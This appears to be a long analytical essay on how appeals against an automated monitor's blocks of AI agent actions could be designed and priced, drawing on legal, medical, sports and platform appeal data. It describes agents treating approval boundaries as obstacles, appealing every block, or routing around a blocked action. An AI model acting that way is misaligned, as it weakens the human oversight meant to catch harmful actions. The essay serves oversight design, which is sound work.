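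The agent often knows the task in the most detail, but it is a poor judge of when to appeal because it aims to complete the task. Claw Times quotes OpenAI's explanation that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". Such an agent gains as much from the release of a harmful action as from the release of a harmless one.

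Call that gain G. As before, let k be the chance that the reviewer releases a harmless action and h the chance that they recognise a harmful one. The expected returns from an appeal are then:

Rc = k × G

Rn = (1 − h) × G

Since G is the same in both cases, any separation has to come from the reviewer. With the careful reviewer, Rc is 0.95G and Rn is 0.05G, which leaves a wide range of costs between them. With the reviewer who recognises 13.6% of harm, Rn rises to 0.864G. If a reviewer releases harmful actions as often as harmless ones, Rc equals Rn and no cost can separate the two cases.

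Differences between tasks make this harder. A single penalty for appealing can separate good cases from bad on every task only if the largest G is less than k ÷ (1 − h) times the smallest. With the careful reviewer, that allows a 19-fold range, but with the weaker one, the largest G can be only about 10% above the smallest. The agent must also be able to tell whether the block was right, because otherwise it expects the same return from appealing right and wrong blocks. Writing an appeal takes an agent almost no effort, so it would have reason to contest all 441 blocks a day unless the company imposed a penalty.

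Users who would bear the harm themselves have no reason to appeal, even to a reviewer who releases everything. For example, they gain nothing by appealing a blocked deletion that would destroy their own work. Appeals can then separate harmless flags from harmful ones without a skilled reviewer, but only if users recognise the danger. Anthropic's testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. If the company's users appealed 85% of harmful blocks and 97% of harmless ones (the rate at which Claude Code users approve ordinary prompts), the harmful share would fall only from 9.4% of flags to 8.3% of appeals. Writing an appeal takes more thought than approving a prompt, so real appeals would probably separate the two better than this. Users also have little reason to hold back when the harm would fall on someone else.

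Codex already gives users a limited form of appeal. After a refusal, the user can select the refused action for a single retry (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*). The automated reviewer then checthe action again, but now also receives the user's explicit authorisation. This can change the outcome, because the reviewer may approve even high-risk actions with enough user authorisation (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*). The retry works well when the only doubt was what the user wanted. It is less suitable when the action could harm other people, because the user's consent doesn't show that those people would agree.

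Those other people have the strongest reason to contest a wrongful pass, but they may not know that the agent is about to act. In the remote branches example, a colleague who still needs a branch could say so at once if the company told them about the planned deletion and gave them time to object.

A sensible division would let users contest blocks and let the owners of shared files, accounts or systems contest actions that put these at risk. The agent could supply evidence for either side, but a person would decide whether to appeal. Giving owners this right would also restore some of the two-sided pressure in Shavell's model, because the company would hear about decisions that were too lenient as well as too strict. The right to appeal would not help with harm spread across many strangers, who may never notice it or may each lose too little to complain.

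## Whether making appeals costly keeps weak ones out

Shavell's separation condition describes a cost that would deter weak appeals and leave strong ones worth making. The costs that courts and agencies impose may not work that way. One test is to compare appeals before and after a cost rises. If the cost deters mainly weak appeals, fewer appeals are filed and a larger share succeed. If it deters people short of money, time or patience, fewer are filed but the success rate doesn't rise.

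Suppose 100 people appeal and half of them win, and then a new cost cuts the number of appeals to 60. If only losing appeals disappeared, 50 of the remaining 60 would win, or 83%. If the success rate stays at 50%, only 30 win, so 20 people with winning cases have given up. With N for the number of appeals and s for the share that succeed, the general formula is:

success rate of the missing appeals = (N before × s before − N after × s after) ÷ (N before − N after)

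When appeals become more costly, their success rate may rise by more than their quality does. Reviewers who know about the higher cost may expect stronger cases and so grant more appeals, as in Daughety and Reinganum's model.

### Tribunal fees in Britain

From July 2013 to July 2017, workers in Britain had to pay to take a claim to an employment tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as unpaid wages, dismissal and discrimination. A simple claim cost £390 and a complex one £1,200, with reductions for people with low incomes and little savings. The fees applied to first claims rather than appeals, but the government hoped they would discourage weak cases.

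The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* counted about 54,000 claims by individuals in the year to June 2013 and about 18,000 in the year to September 2014, a fall of 66%. The ministry estimated that the improving economy would have reduced claims by only about 8%. The share of complaints that succeeded was 16% in June 2013, 12% in January 2014 and 13% in September 2015. These success rates are low because claimants settled or withdrew more than half of all complaints.

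Claims fell from 54,000, of which 16% succeeded, to 18,000, of which 13% succeeded. The formula therefore gives the missing claims a success rate of about 17.5%, slightly higher than that of the claims that remained. If only losing claims had disappeared, the success rate would have tripled to 48%.

The 17.5% figure is rough. Cases took about half a year to finish, so many of those decided by January 2014 began before anyone had to pay. From spring 2014, claimants also had to contact Acas, a conciliation service, before filing, and some strong cases may have settled there. The share of unsuccessful complaints was already rising before the fees. Still, these effects would have to be very large to hide a rise to anywhere near 48%.

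The results are similar when only cases decided at a tribunal hearing are counted. The Law Gazette reported that 11% of claims won at a hearing and 7% lost in 2012/13, while 6% won and 6% lost in the last three months of 2015. Claimants therefore won about 61% of these decisions in the first period and 50% in the second. In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court case that ended the fees, the government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

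One reason the fees sorted claims so badly is that they took no account of how much a claim was worth. A tribunal would normally order the losing employer to refund the fee, so a claimant breaks even when

chance of winning = fee ÷ (award + fee)

That holds only if employers pay. A government study cited in the judgment found that 49% of successful claimants received their full award, 16% received part of it and 35% received nothing. If partial payments averaged half the award, successful claimants collected about 57% of what employers owed them. The table shows how high a claimant's chance of winning had to be for a claim to be worth bringing. The first two awards come from Adams and Prassl's *Vexatious Claims*, and the third from the judgment.

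| Claim | Fee | Median award | Chance needed if employers pay in full | Chance needed if winners collect 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid wages | £390 | £600 | 39% | 69% |
| Unfair dismissal | £1,200 | £5,016 | 19% | 34% |
| Race discrimination | £1,200 | £13,760 | 8% | 14% |

At the lower collection rate, a worker with a 60% chance of winning £600 in unpaid wages would lose money on average by claiming, while one with a 20% chance of winning £13,760 would gain. The fee therefore deterred some strong claims for small sums and let through weak claims for large ones. Using survey data, Adams and Prassl found that people expecting smaller awards were more likely to be put off by fees, even after allowing for the merits of their claims. Small awards also became rarer among successful race discrimination claims, with the share under £3,000 falling from 34% before the fees to 8% by 2015/16.

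Eurofound's *UK fees regime for employment tribunals hits women and the low paid* describes a smaller study by the charity Citizens Advice of 182 cases in 2014. Four in five had at least an even chance of success, but only 31% of the potentially successful cases were likely or certain to go to a tribunal. The cases came from people who had sought the charity's help, so they may not be typical.

Appeals also carried a fee, of £1,600 each. The number of appeals fell by 39% in the first year and was 53% below its earlier level in the second. There were also far fewer decisions to appeal against, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the appeal fee. The ministry's review gives no success rates for appeals.

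### Why the Supreme Court struck the fees down

The Supreme Court held that the fees were unlawful because they effectively denied some people access to justice. Nobody had testified that they could not afford to bring a claim, but the court needed only a real risk that the fees would deny people access, and it inferred one from the sharp, lasting fall in claims. It held that a fee is unaffordable if a low- or middle-income family can pay it only by giving up ordinary, reasonable spending.

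The court added that a fee can block access even for people who can afford it, if it makes bringing a claim "futile or irrational". For example, no sensible person would pay a £390 fee to pursue a £500 claim unless they were almost certain to win and collect the money. The government also hadn't shown that it needed fees this high to discourage weak claims.

The court also rejected the idea that a claim benefits only the person who brings it. Employers respect workers' rights partly because workers can enforce them, and decisions in individual cases guide everyone else.

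A company that reviews blocked agent actions has no such legal duty to its users, but an appeal form can create the same problem. If the form takes five minutes, a user who would save six minutes by winning needs an 83% chance of success to break even, while a user who would save two hours needs only 4%. Some sorting by stakes is useful when the company has 441 flags and 100 reviews. But the monitor may make the same small mistake hundreds of times without any user finding it worth contesting. The company could let users who meet the same wrongful block file a joint appeal. British tribunals similarly let ten workers with the same simple complaint share a £780 fee.

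### Disability claims after offices closed

A system can make appeals harder to file without charging a fee. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed field offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. They used the agency's records of closing dates, waiting times, call volumes and applicants' characteristics, including their ZIP codes, to follow applications from the surrounding areas.

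Applications fell by 10% after a closing, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, and the decline persisted. If the whole fall in recipients came from people who no longer applied, those people would have been approved at 1.6 times the average rate. Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it's harder to apply?* draws the same conclusion from an earlier version of the study, where the declines were 11% and 13% and the ratio was therefore about 1.2. Both ratios may be too high, because some people probably still applied but failed for lack of help with the paperwork. Either way, the closings kept benefits from people who would otherwise have qualified.

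The largest losses were among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Perhaps those with the most severe conditions could more easily qualify without help. Deshpande and Li also found that crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys or a lack of information. Much of the burden was therefore probably the wait.

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tedious application process can improve targeting. People who earn more give up more income by spending an afternoon in a queue, so the queue discourages those who need help least. In their appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the same kind of model can give the opposite result if applying is mentally demanding, because a difficult form is hardest for the people the programme is meant to reach. Whether an obstacle improves the pool of applicants depends on who finds it hardest,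 which may be unrelated to the merits of their cases.

### A higher fee with more appeals

The fee for US immigration appeals recently rose steeply. Before July 2025, appealing an immigration judge's decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals cost $110, according to Mehta and Box (2025). A new law added $900, and the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, set the combined fee at $1,010. The $900 portion will rise with inflation every year (Executive Office for Immigration Review, 2026).

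Appeals did not fall after the new fee took effect. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026) records 50,426 appeals in the year to September 2024 and 99,603 in the following year, when the fee applied for only about the last three months. People filed another 28,359 from October to December 2025, 14% more than in an average quarter of the previous year.

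The fee may still have deterred some people, because there were also many more decisions to appeal. Center for Immigration Studies' *Immigration Court No-Shows Increase as Backlog Falls and Asylum Denials Rise* (2025), published by an advocacy group but based on official statistics, reports nearly 59,000 asylum denials in the nine months to June 2025, 53% more than in all of the previous year. TRAC (2026), which tracks the courts' caseload, found that judges ordered deportation in 79.6% of completed cases through February 2026.

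The official table gives no success rates either, so we can't tell from it whether the appeals became stronger. Someone who expects to lose may also find an appeal worth $1,010 if it postpones deportation. At the end of 2025 the board had 219,945 appeals pending, about six times as many as it completed in the previous year. A long queue can attract weak appeals when the person appealing benefits from the wait.

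### Paying only when the challenge fails

Some sports leagues penalize only the appeals that fail. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, with a camera system making the final decision. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Every team has at least one challenge at the start of each extra inning, even if it has used up its original two.

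Let p be the chance that a challenge succeeds, V the value of getting the call reversed, and K the value of keeping a challenge for later. A challenge is worth making when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × K, or:

p > K ÷ (K + V)

If a challenge has probability p of succeeding and the team loses K only when it fails, the expected penalty is (1 − p) × K. A challenge with a 20% chance of success therefore has eight times the expected penalty of one with a 90% chance, whereas a flat fee would be the same for both. Rich and poor teams also get the same number of challenges.

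Over the regular season, players made 10,557 challenges and won 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Umpires get most calls right, so players who challenged at random would have won far less often. But there was no season of unlimited challenges to compare with, so it isn't clear how much of the 54% comes from the quota and how much from players' ability to judge pitches.

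Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. In the 2025 trial in Triple-A, the highest minor league, batters won 45% and fielders nearly 55%. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026) suggests that catchers can take a longer view of the game, while batters have only brief turns at the plate. A batter also gets much of the benefit when a call is reversed, but a failed challenge leaves the whole team with one fewer. Several AI agents sharing a limited number of appeals would have a similar reason to overuse them.

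Players also appear to make weaker challenges when more is at stake, as the formula predicts. In part-season figures from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, challenges succeeded 46.5% of the time in the most important situations and 56.7% in fairly unimportant ones. However, the success rate didn't fall steadily as importance rose, since it was 56.6% in the second most important group.

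The quota probably also deters some good challenges. Over the season, teams averaged about one failed challenge per game, half the number the rules allowed. FanGraphs' *The Untapped Keg of Overturnable Pitches* (2026) argues that the Milwaukee Brewers could have produced even more offence from overturnable calls.

A high success rate can therefore be a sign of too much caution. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75. William Contreras of Milwaukee won only 57%, but he made 185 challenges, and by the league's estimate they prevented more runs than any other catcher's. A company that rewards users or agents for their success rate would encourage them to appeal only the most obvious errors.

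Success rates can also change even if the cost of appealing stays the same. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) found that batters won a larger share of their challenges in the playoffs, even as teams challenged more often. Players may have improved with practice. Those who appeal could likewise improve in the months after a company changes its appeal rules.

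Cricket has a similar quota, but a team can keep its review when ball-tracking shows that the original decision was too close to overturn, so the team isn't penalized for a reasonable challenge that narrowly fails. Tennis long allowed players a few wrong challenges per set, but many tournaments now use cameras to call every line and no longer need challenges. A quota makes sense only while the more accurate check is too expensive or too slow to use on everything.

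### What an agent could pay

An AI agent has no money of its own, so a measure to discourage appeals will affect its behaviour only if it interferes with something the agent is trying to do. Four possible measures are limiting the number of appeals, requiring evidence, imposing a delay, and applying closer review after a failed appeal. The predictions below come from the formulas and from evidence on people, not from results with deployed agents.

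A limited stock that shrinks only after failures falls harder on weak appeals. Let G again be the agent's gain from a release, and k and h the reviewer's chances of judging a harmless and a harmful action correctly. Losing a challenge costs the agent K. It stops contesting correct blocks when (1 − h) × G is less than h × K, and still contests wrongful ones when k × G is greater than (1 − k) × K. One value of K can achieve both on every task only if:

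largest G ÷ smallest G < [k ÷ (1 − k)] × [h ÷ (1 − h)]

With the careful reviewer, that allows a 361-fold range of gains, compared with 19-fold for a flat penalty on every appeal. With the reviewer who recognises 13.6% of harm, the range is only about threefold, but still better than the 10% difference under the flat penalty.

With a limited stock of challenges, an agent has reason to save them for blocks that matter and that it expects to overturn. This incentive is weak near the end of a session, when unused challenges are about to expire, or if every new session brings a fresh supply. The company could give each project a stock instead, but then agents on the same project might use up one another's challenges. An agent that has run out of challenges, or is saving them, leaves wrongful blocks in place, so its user should still be able to appeal.

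A stock of appeals also wouldn't shorten this company's queue much. The careful reviewer would release about 87% of blocked actions even if agents appealed at random, so a stock of two would last for about 15 appeals on average. Baseball's rule limits challenges because umpires are usually right. A stock, like a first look, would therefore work better on a higher rung, where the decisions being appealed are more often right.

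Requiring evidence discourages weak appeals more than strong ones only if the reviewer can check the evidence. An agent can write a persuasive explanation for almost any action, so asking for a written justification mainly rewards fluent writing. A record of who last used a branch, by contrast, can count against an appeal, for example if a colleague used the branch yesterday. The harness should collect the record itself, so that the agent can't choose only the favourable parts. Requiring such records also rewards the agent for checking the facts before it acts. If agents stop appealing because the required record doesn't exist, some harmless actions will stay blocked, and the company should then accept other kinds of proof. It should also not make users assemble technical evidence, since that would discourage the people who understand the system least, much as the office closings did.

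Delaying appeals does not separate weak ones from strong ones. If the company held every appeal for an hour, an agent with other work could do that in the meantime, while a user with an urgent deadline would suffer from the wait. The delay favours tasks that can wait. The disability study suggests that waiting can drive out strong cases. An agent that stops appealing because of the delay will drop the task or look for another way to do it, and its urgent, harmless actions are the most likely to stay blocked.

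Closer review after a failed appeal, like a limited stock of appeals, penalizes agents more for weak appeals because those fail more often. But if agents made 100 random appeals, the careful reviewer would reject about 13, and ten extra human checks after each rejection would add about 130 reviews, more than the whole daily budget. A slower automated monitor could do most of these checks.

The prospect of extra review also gives an agent a reason never to appeal, so the company shouldn't treat a clean appeal record as evidence that an agent is safe. It should make the extra review short and have it end automatically, so that one unlucky appeal doesn't discourage the agent from contesting later mistakes.

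The company could test any of these measures before adopting it everywhere. For example, it could give a random half of its teams a limited stock of appeals and leave the others with unlimited appeals. Reviewers shouldn't know which half an appeal came from, because they might favour appeals from teams with a limited stock. The company would need about 200 appeals from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 87% to 95%. Reviewing them would take its full review budget for four days.

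## What reversal rates in courts and agencies reveal

If the company tests a new appeal rule on a random half of its teams, it can attribute a change in the success rate to the rule. Most published reversal rates come without such a comparison, and they don't measure how often the first decision was wrong. Appeal judges review only the rulings that somebody chose to appeal, and they may leave a wrong ruling in place. So if they overturn 8% of the rulings they review, the share of all trial rulings that are wrong may be higher or lower than 8%.

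### How a 5% error rate becomes a 27% reversal rate

Suppose a share e of first decisions are wrong. Losers appeal a wrong decision with probability A and a right one with probability a. The reviewer then reverses a wrong decision with probability R and a right one with probability r. Capitals stand for wrong decisions and small letters for right ones, so:

reversal rate = [e × A × R + (1 − e) × a × r] ÷ [e × A + (1 − e) × a]

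Suppose 5% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and losers appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. That makes 200 + 475 = 675 appeals. If the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong decisions that are appealed and 5% of the right ones, that makes 160 + 24 = 184 reversals. The reversal rate is 184 ÷ 675, or about 27%, more than five times the 5% error rate.

Appeals correct fewer errors than that 27% might suggest. Nobody appeals 300 of the 500 wrong decisions, and the reviewer upholds another 40 and reverses 24 decisions that were right. The error rate falls only from 5% to 3.6%.

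The next table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | Error rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 27% |
| Losers appeal right and wrong decisions equally often | 5% | 9% |
| Losers appeal 20% of right decisions | 5% | 12% |
| Reviewer reverses 30% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones | 5% | 10% |
| More first decisions are wrong | 10% | 40% |
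| More are wrong, and losers appeal 20% of right decisions | 10% | 19% |

Between the first row and the last, the error rate doubles and the reversal rate falls by about a third.

An outsider usually knows only the appeal rate and the reversal rate, but the formula has five unknowns. Even if the reviewer never erred, those two numbers would set only wide limits on the error rate. It would be at least the appeal rate times the reversal rate, and at most that figure plus the share of decisions that nobody appealed. With 6.75% of decisions appealed and 27% of those reversed, the error rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 95%.

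### Courts that must hear appeals

In the US federal system, the loser at trial can usually appeal to a regional court of appeals, called a circuit, which has to rule on the case. The reversal rate was 7.9% in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts. The table gives the rate for each type of case. Its last column, calculated from the same figures, counts only cases that the court either affirmed or reversed.

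| Type of case | Decided on the merits | Reversed | Official reversal rate | Reversed, as a share of affirmed and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 6,962 | 521 | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Prisoner petitions, US government a party | 1,444 | 57 | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| Other civil, US government a party | 1,363 | 155 | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Prisoner petitions, private | 3,237 | 151 | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Other civil, private | 5,602 | 647 | 11.5% | 13.0% |
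| Bankruptcy | 648 | 28 | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Appeals from government agencies | 2,454 | 152 | 6.2% | 7.0% |

By the official rate, prisoners win less than half as often as other civil appellants, mostly because of how the courts count cases. Many prisoners need permission, called a certificate of appealability, before a court will hear their appeal in full. The official total includes 2,226 cases that ended at this stage, nearly all of them prisoner petitions. Among cases that the court affirmed or reversed, prisoners won almost as often as other appellants.

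A single court can distort the national figures too. The D.C. Circuit reversed 153 of the 176 criminal cases it decided, and without that court's cases the national criminal reversal rate would be 5.4%. In January 2025, President Trump pardoned most of the people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and their appeals went to that court, so many of these reversals probably had nothing to do with mistakes at trial. The Second Circuit pulled the national bankruptcy rate down by reversing only one of 417 cases, perhaps because many of them were related. In the rest of the country, the bankruptcy rate was 11.7%, about the same as for private civil cases.

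A further reason for the low rates is deference, which means that a higher court accepts some decisions it might not have made itself. Courts of appeals decide questions of law afresh. But they overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong, and they usually overlook errors that didn't affect the outcome. If the probabilities R and r are known, the formula can be turned round to give the share of appealed decisions that were wrong:

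share of appealed decisions that were wrong = (reversal rate − r) ÷ (R − r)

If a court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, a reversal rate of 7.9% means that about 4% of the appealed decisions were wrong. If a more deferential court reverses 30% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones, the same reversal rate means that about 24% were wrong. Nobody has measured these two rates for the federal courts, because that would require knowing the right answer to each case.

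The reversal rate also depends on what counts as a reversal. U.S. Courts counts a case as affirmed even if the court reversed part of the decision, which lowers the rate. Shavell estimated in 2010 that about three quarters of appeals throughout the United States fail, so about a quarter succeed, roughly three times the federal figure.

### Courts that choose their cases

The US Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. According to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, it reversed 47 of 63 (74.6%) in the term that began in October 2024. Its average since 2007 is 71.4%.

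The court receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a term and takes a case only if four of the nine justices vote to hear it. It decided 68 argued cases in each of the 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The 47 reversals are therefore about 0.6% of petitions.

Selection and deference both help explain why this reversal rate is more than nine times that of the courts of appeals. The justices hear few cases, so they have little reason to take one they think was decided correctly, unless lower courts disagree about the law and need a single answer. If they took only cases involving such disagreements, and picked one from either side at random, they would reverse about half. A rate above 70% suggests that they tend to choose decisions they doubt. They also mostly decide questions of law, on which they owe the lower court no deference.

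The Texas Supreme Court, which also selects most of its cases, has nearly the same reversal rate. It heard 64 cases in its 2025–26 term and reversed 75.8% of them, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics 2025-2026 Term* (2026). Because the two courts have different judges and apply different law, the similarity makes it more likely that the rate reflects how such courts choose cases than how well lower courts work.

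Comparisons of reversal rates between circuits are still popular. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) lists a rate of 100% for four circuits and 77% for the Fifth Circuit. The First Circuit's 100% came from two cases and the Fourth Circuit's from eight. If every circuit had the long-run average rate of 71.4%, a circuit with eight cases would still be reversed in all of them about 7% of the time. The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in all 12 of its cases in the 2021 term, but in only 5 of 10 in the 2023 term.

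The Fifth Circuit's 77% reversal rate comes from 10 reversals in 13 cases. Those 10 reversals are equivalent to about 0.3% of the 3,103 appeals the circuit decided on the merits in the year to September 2025. In the following term, by The Texas Lawbook's count, the justices reversed or vacated 8 of the circuit's cases, affirmed 3 and dismissed 1. *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reports that the justices found fault with circuit rulings less often in that term than in other recent ones. The drop could reflect better rulings or a different choice of cases.

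### Plaintiffs and defendants

Reversal rates also depend on which side appeals. *Appeal from Jury or Judge Trial* (Clermont and Eisenberg, 2001) linked records of federal civil trials to the appeals that followed. Defendants who appealed after losing before a jury won a reversal 31% of the time, compared with 13% for plaintiffs. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2009) found a similar gap in 549 appeals from trials in 46 large counties, with reversal rates of 41.5% for defendants and 21.5% for plaintiffs.

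Selection could produce such a gap. If defendants, who are often companies or insurers, appeal only when their lawyers see a clear error, while plaintiffs appeal out of disappointment, defendants will win more often even before an impartial court. Clermont and Eisenberg tested such explanations and concluded that selection alone didn't account for the difference. They suspected that appeal judges believe juries favour plaintiffs, and so examine verdicts for plaintiffs more closely. Selection is hard to rule out completely because court records don't show how strong each appeal was.

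Reviewers of agent actions could hold a similar belief. For example, if they think the monitor is too strict about network access, they may overturn blocks of that kind more readily than the evidence justifies. The reversals would then seem to confirm their belief.

### Insurance, benefits and social media posts

Agencies and companies that make millions of decisions resemble a monitor more than courts do. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers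 fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

These appeals go first to the insurer, which decides again and does not have to defer to its earlier decision. It may also see documents the doctor left out the first time. KFF points out that a high overturn rate may reflect these missing documents as well as wrong refusals. KFF also counts a partial change as a success for the appellant, whereas the federal courts count it as a failure.

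About 380,000 refusals, or 9.3% of the total, were reversed. Another 3.6 million were never appealed. If the insurers would have overturned a quarter of those on appeal, that would be about 900,000 more reversals, over twice as many as actually occurred. The true number is unknown, since people with strong cases may have been much more likely to appeal.

Comparing insurers doesn't settle whether people appeal only their strongest cases. If they did, insurers with few appeals should have high overturn rates. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, but also the lowest overturn rate, 51.0%, compared with 95.5% at Centene, another large insurer. However, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

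Refusal rates are also hard to compare. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member while UnitedHealth received one, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine treatments will have a low refusal rate, just as a monitor that reviews many obviously safe commands will have a low false positive rate.

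In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, the overturn rate was much lower. In 2022 people appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. The rate differed greatly by type of service:

| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Some medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

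People were least likely to challenge the equipment refusals, but most likely to succeed when they did. This would happen if only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment. But the first decisions on equipment may also have been worse, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the figures.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a Medicare Advantage overturn rate of 67% for 2025, but the drop from the earlier 80.7% may reflect a change in method. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF averaged the insurers' rates, weighted by membership. If one insurer overturns 950 of 1,000 appeals and another with the same number of members overturns 4 of 10, pooling the appeals gives a rate of 94%, while averaging by membership gives 67.5%.

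Reversal rates in 2025 were lower in two other markets, at 47% for privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that, of the three markets, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its refusal. KFF cites a suggestion by the US health department's inspector general that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more closely at their own refusals. If so, a high reversal rate is partly a sign that insurers are reconsidering their refusals honestly.

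Appeals over US disability benefits have two further levels with very different standards. A person refused benefits can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge, who decides the claim afresh and can accept new medical evidence. In recent years these judges have allowed roughly half of the claims they decided. Some claimants had become sicker since the first refusal, so that refusal may have been correct at the time.

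Claimants who lose at the hearing can go to a federal court. The court must uphold the decision if "substantial evidence" supports it, a standard that the Supreme Court has described as "not high". Yet Gelbach and Marcus (2016), in *A Study of Social Security Disability Litigation in the Federal Courts*, found that courts sent back about 45% of the cases, so a deferential standard doesn't guarantee a low reversal rate. Lawyers in these cases are usually paid only if they win, which gives them a reason to turn away weak ones. Courts also often send a case back only because the hearing judge didn't explain the decision properly, and the agency may refuse the claim again.

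Social media companies handle even more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to let users contest a removed post or suspended account for free, and platforms can't rely solely on automated systems to decide these appeals. By the European Commission's count, users have contested roughly 165 million decisions since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30%. On appeal, a platform applies its own rules again and has no duty to defer to its first decision.

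Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Outside reviewers may be more willing than the platform to find fault. But the very few people who pursue a dispute that far are unusually determined, so their cases may be stronger.

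### Reading the reversals of a monitor's blocks

The careful reviewer's 87% release rate on randomly appealed blocks would be alarming for a court, but here it is high mostly because harm is rare. The rate therefore changes when harm becomes more or less common, even if the monitor stays the same. The table compares the careful reviewer with the reviewer who recognises only 13.6% of harmful actions, when appeals are random. Both release 95% of harmless actions.

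| Harmful actions a day | Reversal rate, careful reviewer | Reversal rate, weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 95% |
| 50 | 87% | 94% |
| 500 | 49% | 91% |

A fall in the careful reviewer's reversal rate could mean that the monitor has improved or that agents have become more dangerous. The weaker reviewer's rate would hardly change even if harm increased a hundredfold.

Unlike the courts, the company can use planted test cases to estimate how often its reviewers release harmless actions (R) and harmful ones (r), the two rates in the formula for the share of appealed decisions that were wrong. For the careful reviewer, a reversal rate of 87% means that (0.87 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or about 91%, of the appealed blocks were wrongful. For the weaker reviewer, the denominator is only 0.086, so an error of one percentage point in the reversal rate shifts the result by about 12 points. Even an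 accurate estimate covers only the blocks that users appealed.

A trend in the reversal rate is most useful within one category of action, such as deleting remote branches, while the rules stay the same. That means the same people can appeal, at the same cost, to reviewers who see the same kind of evidence and apply the same standard. If the company told reviewers to release an action only when the monitor was clearly wrong, they might release half of the harmless actions and 1% of the harmful ones. The reversal rate would drop from 87% to 45% with no change in the monitor. A new fee or quota could also change the rate by changing who appeals.

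According to U.S. Courts, the D.C. Circuit reversed 13 of 82 agency decisions in the year to September 2024 and 13 of 86 the following year, so its reversal rate for these cases barely changed. In the First Circuit, the reversal rate for all types of case rose from 10.7% to 14.4%, even though there were 76 reversals in both years, as the number of cases decided fell from 720 to 572. Anyone tracking a monitor should therefore record the number of blocks, appeals and reversals as well as the reversal rate.

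Small changes in a category's reversal rate may also be due to chance. With 300 appeals a month and a reversal rate near 87%, two months can easily differ by five percentage points even when nothing has changed. With 30 appeals a month, a difference would have to be about 17 points to stand out from chance.

Recording why each reversal happened helps identify what to fix. A user who appeals a blocked deletion may explain that the branches were their own, which was missing from the monitor's input. The block may have been reasonable given that input, and the remedy is to include the missing information next time. If the reviewer reads the same material as the monitor and disagrees, the monitor's instructions may need correcting. Medicare's published figures combine these two kinds of reversal, so nobody can tell how many refusals were mistakes and how many were due to missing paperwork.

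Comparing reversal rates across categories is much riskier. Suppose 60% of the company's blocks on urgent payments are wrongful, and users appeal 80% of the wrongful blocks and 10% of the rest. For deletions of test files, 90% of blocks are wrongful, but users appeal only 5% of blocks, wrongful or not, because recreating the situation is easy. The careful reviewer would release 88% of the appealed payments and 86% of the appealed deletions. The payment monitor would look slightly worse, although its blocks are right four times as often (40% versus 10%).

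The number of appeals is an even weaker guide to how often the monitor is wrong. If users appealed only 4 of the company's 441 daily blocks, reviewers would release three or four, less than 1% of all blocks, but about 400 blocks a day would still be wrongful. Users may not know that they can appeal, may expect to lose, or may find it quicker to do the task another way. Someone has to review a sample of the other 437 blocks to learn how often the monitor is wrong about them.

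## How to check decisions that nobody appeals

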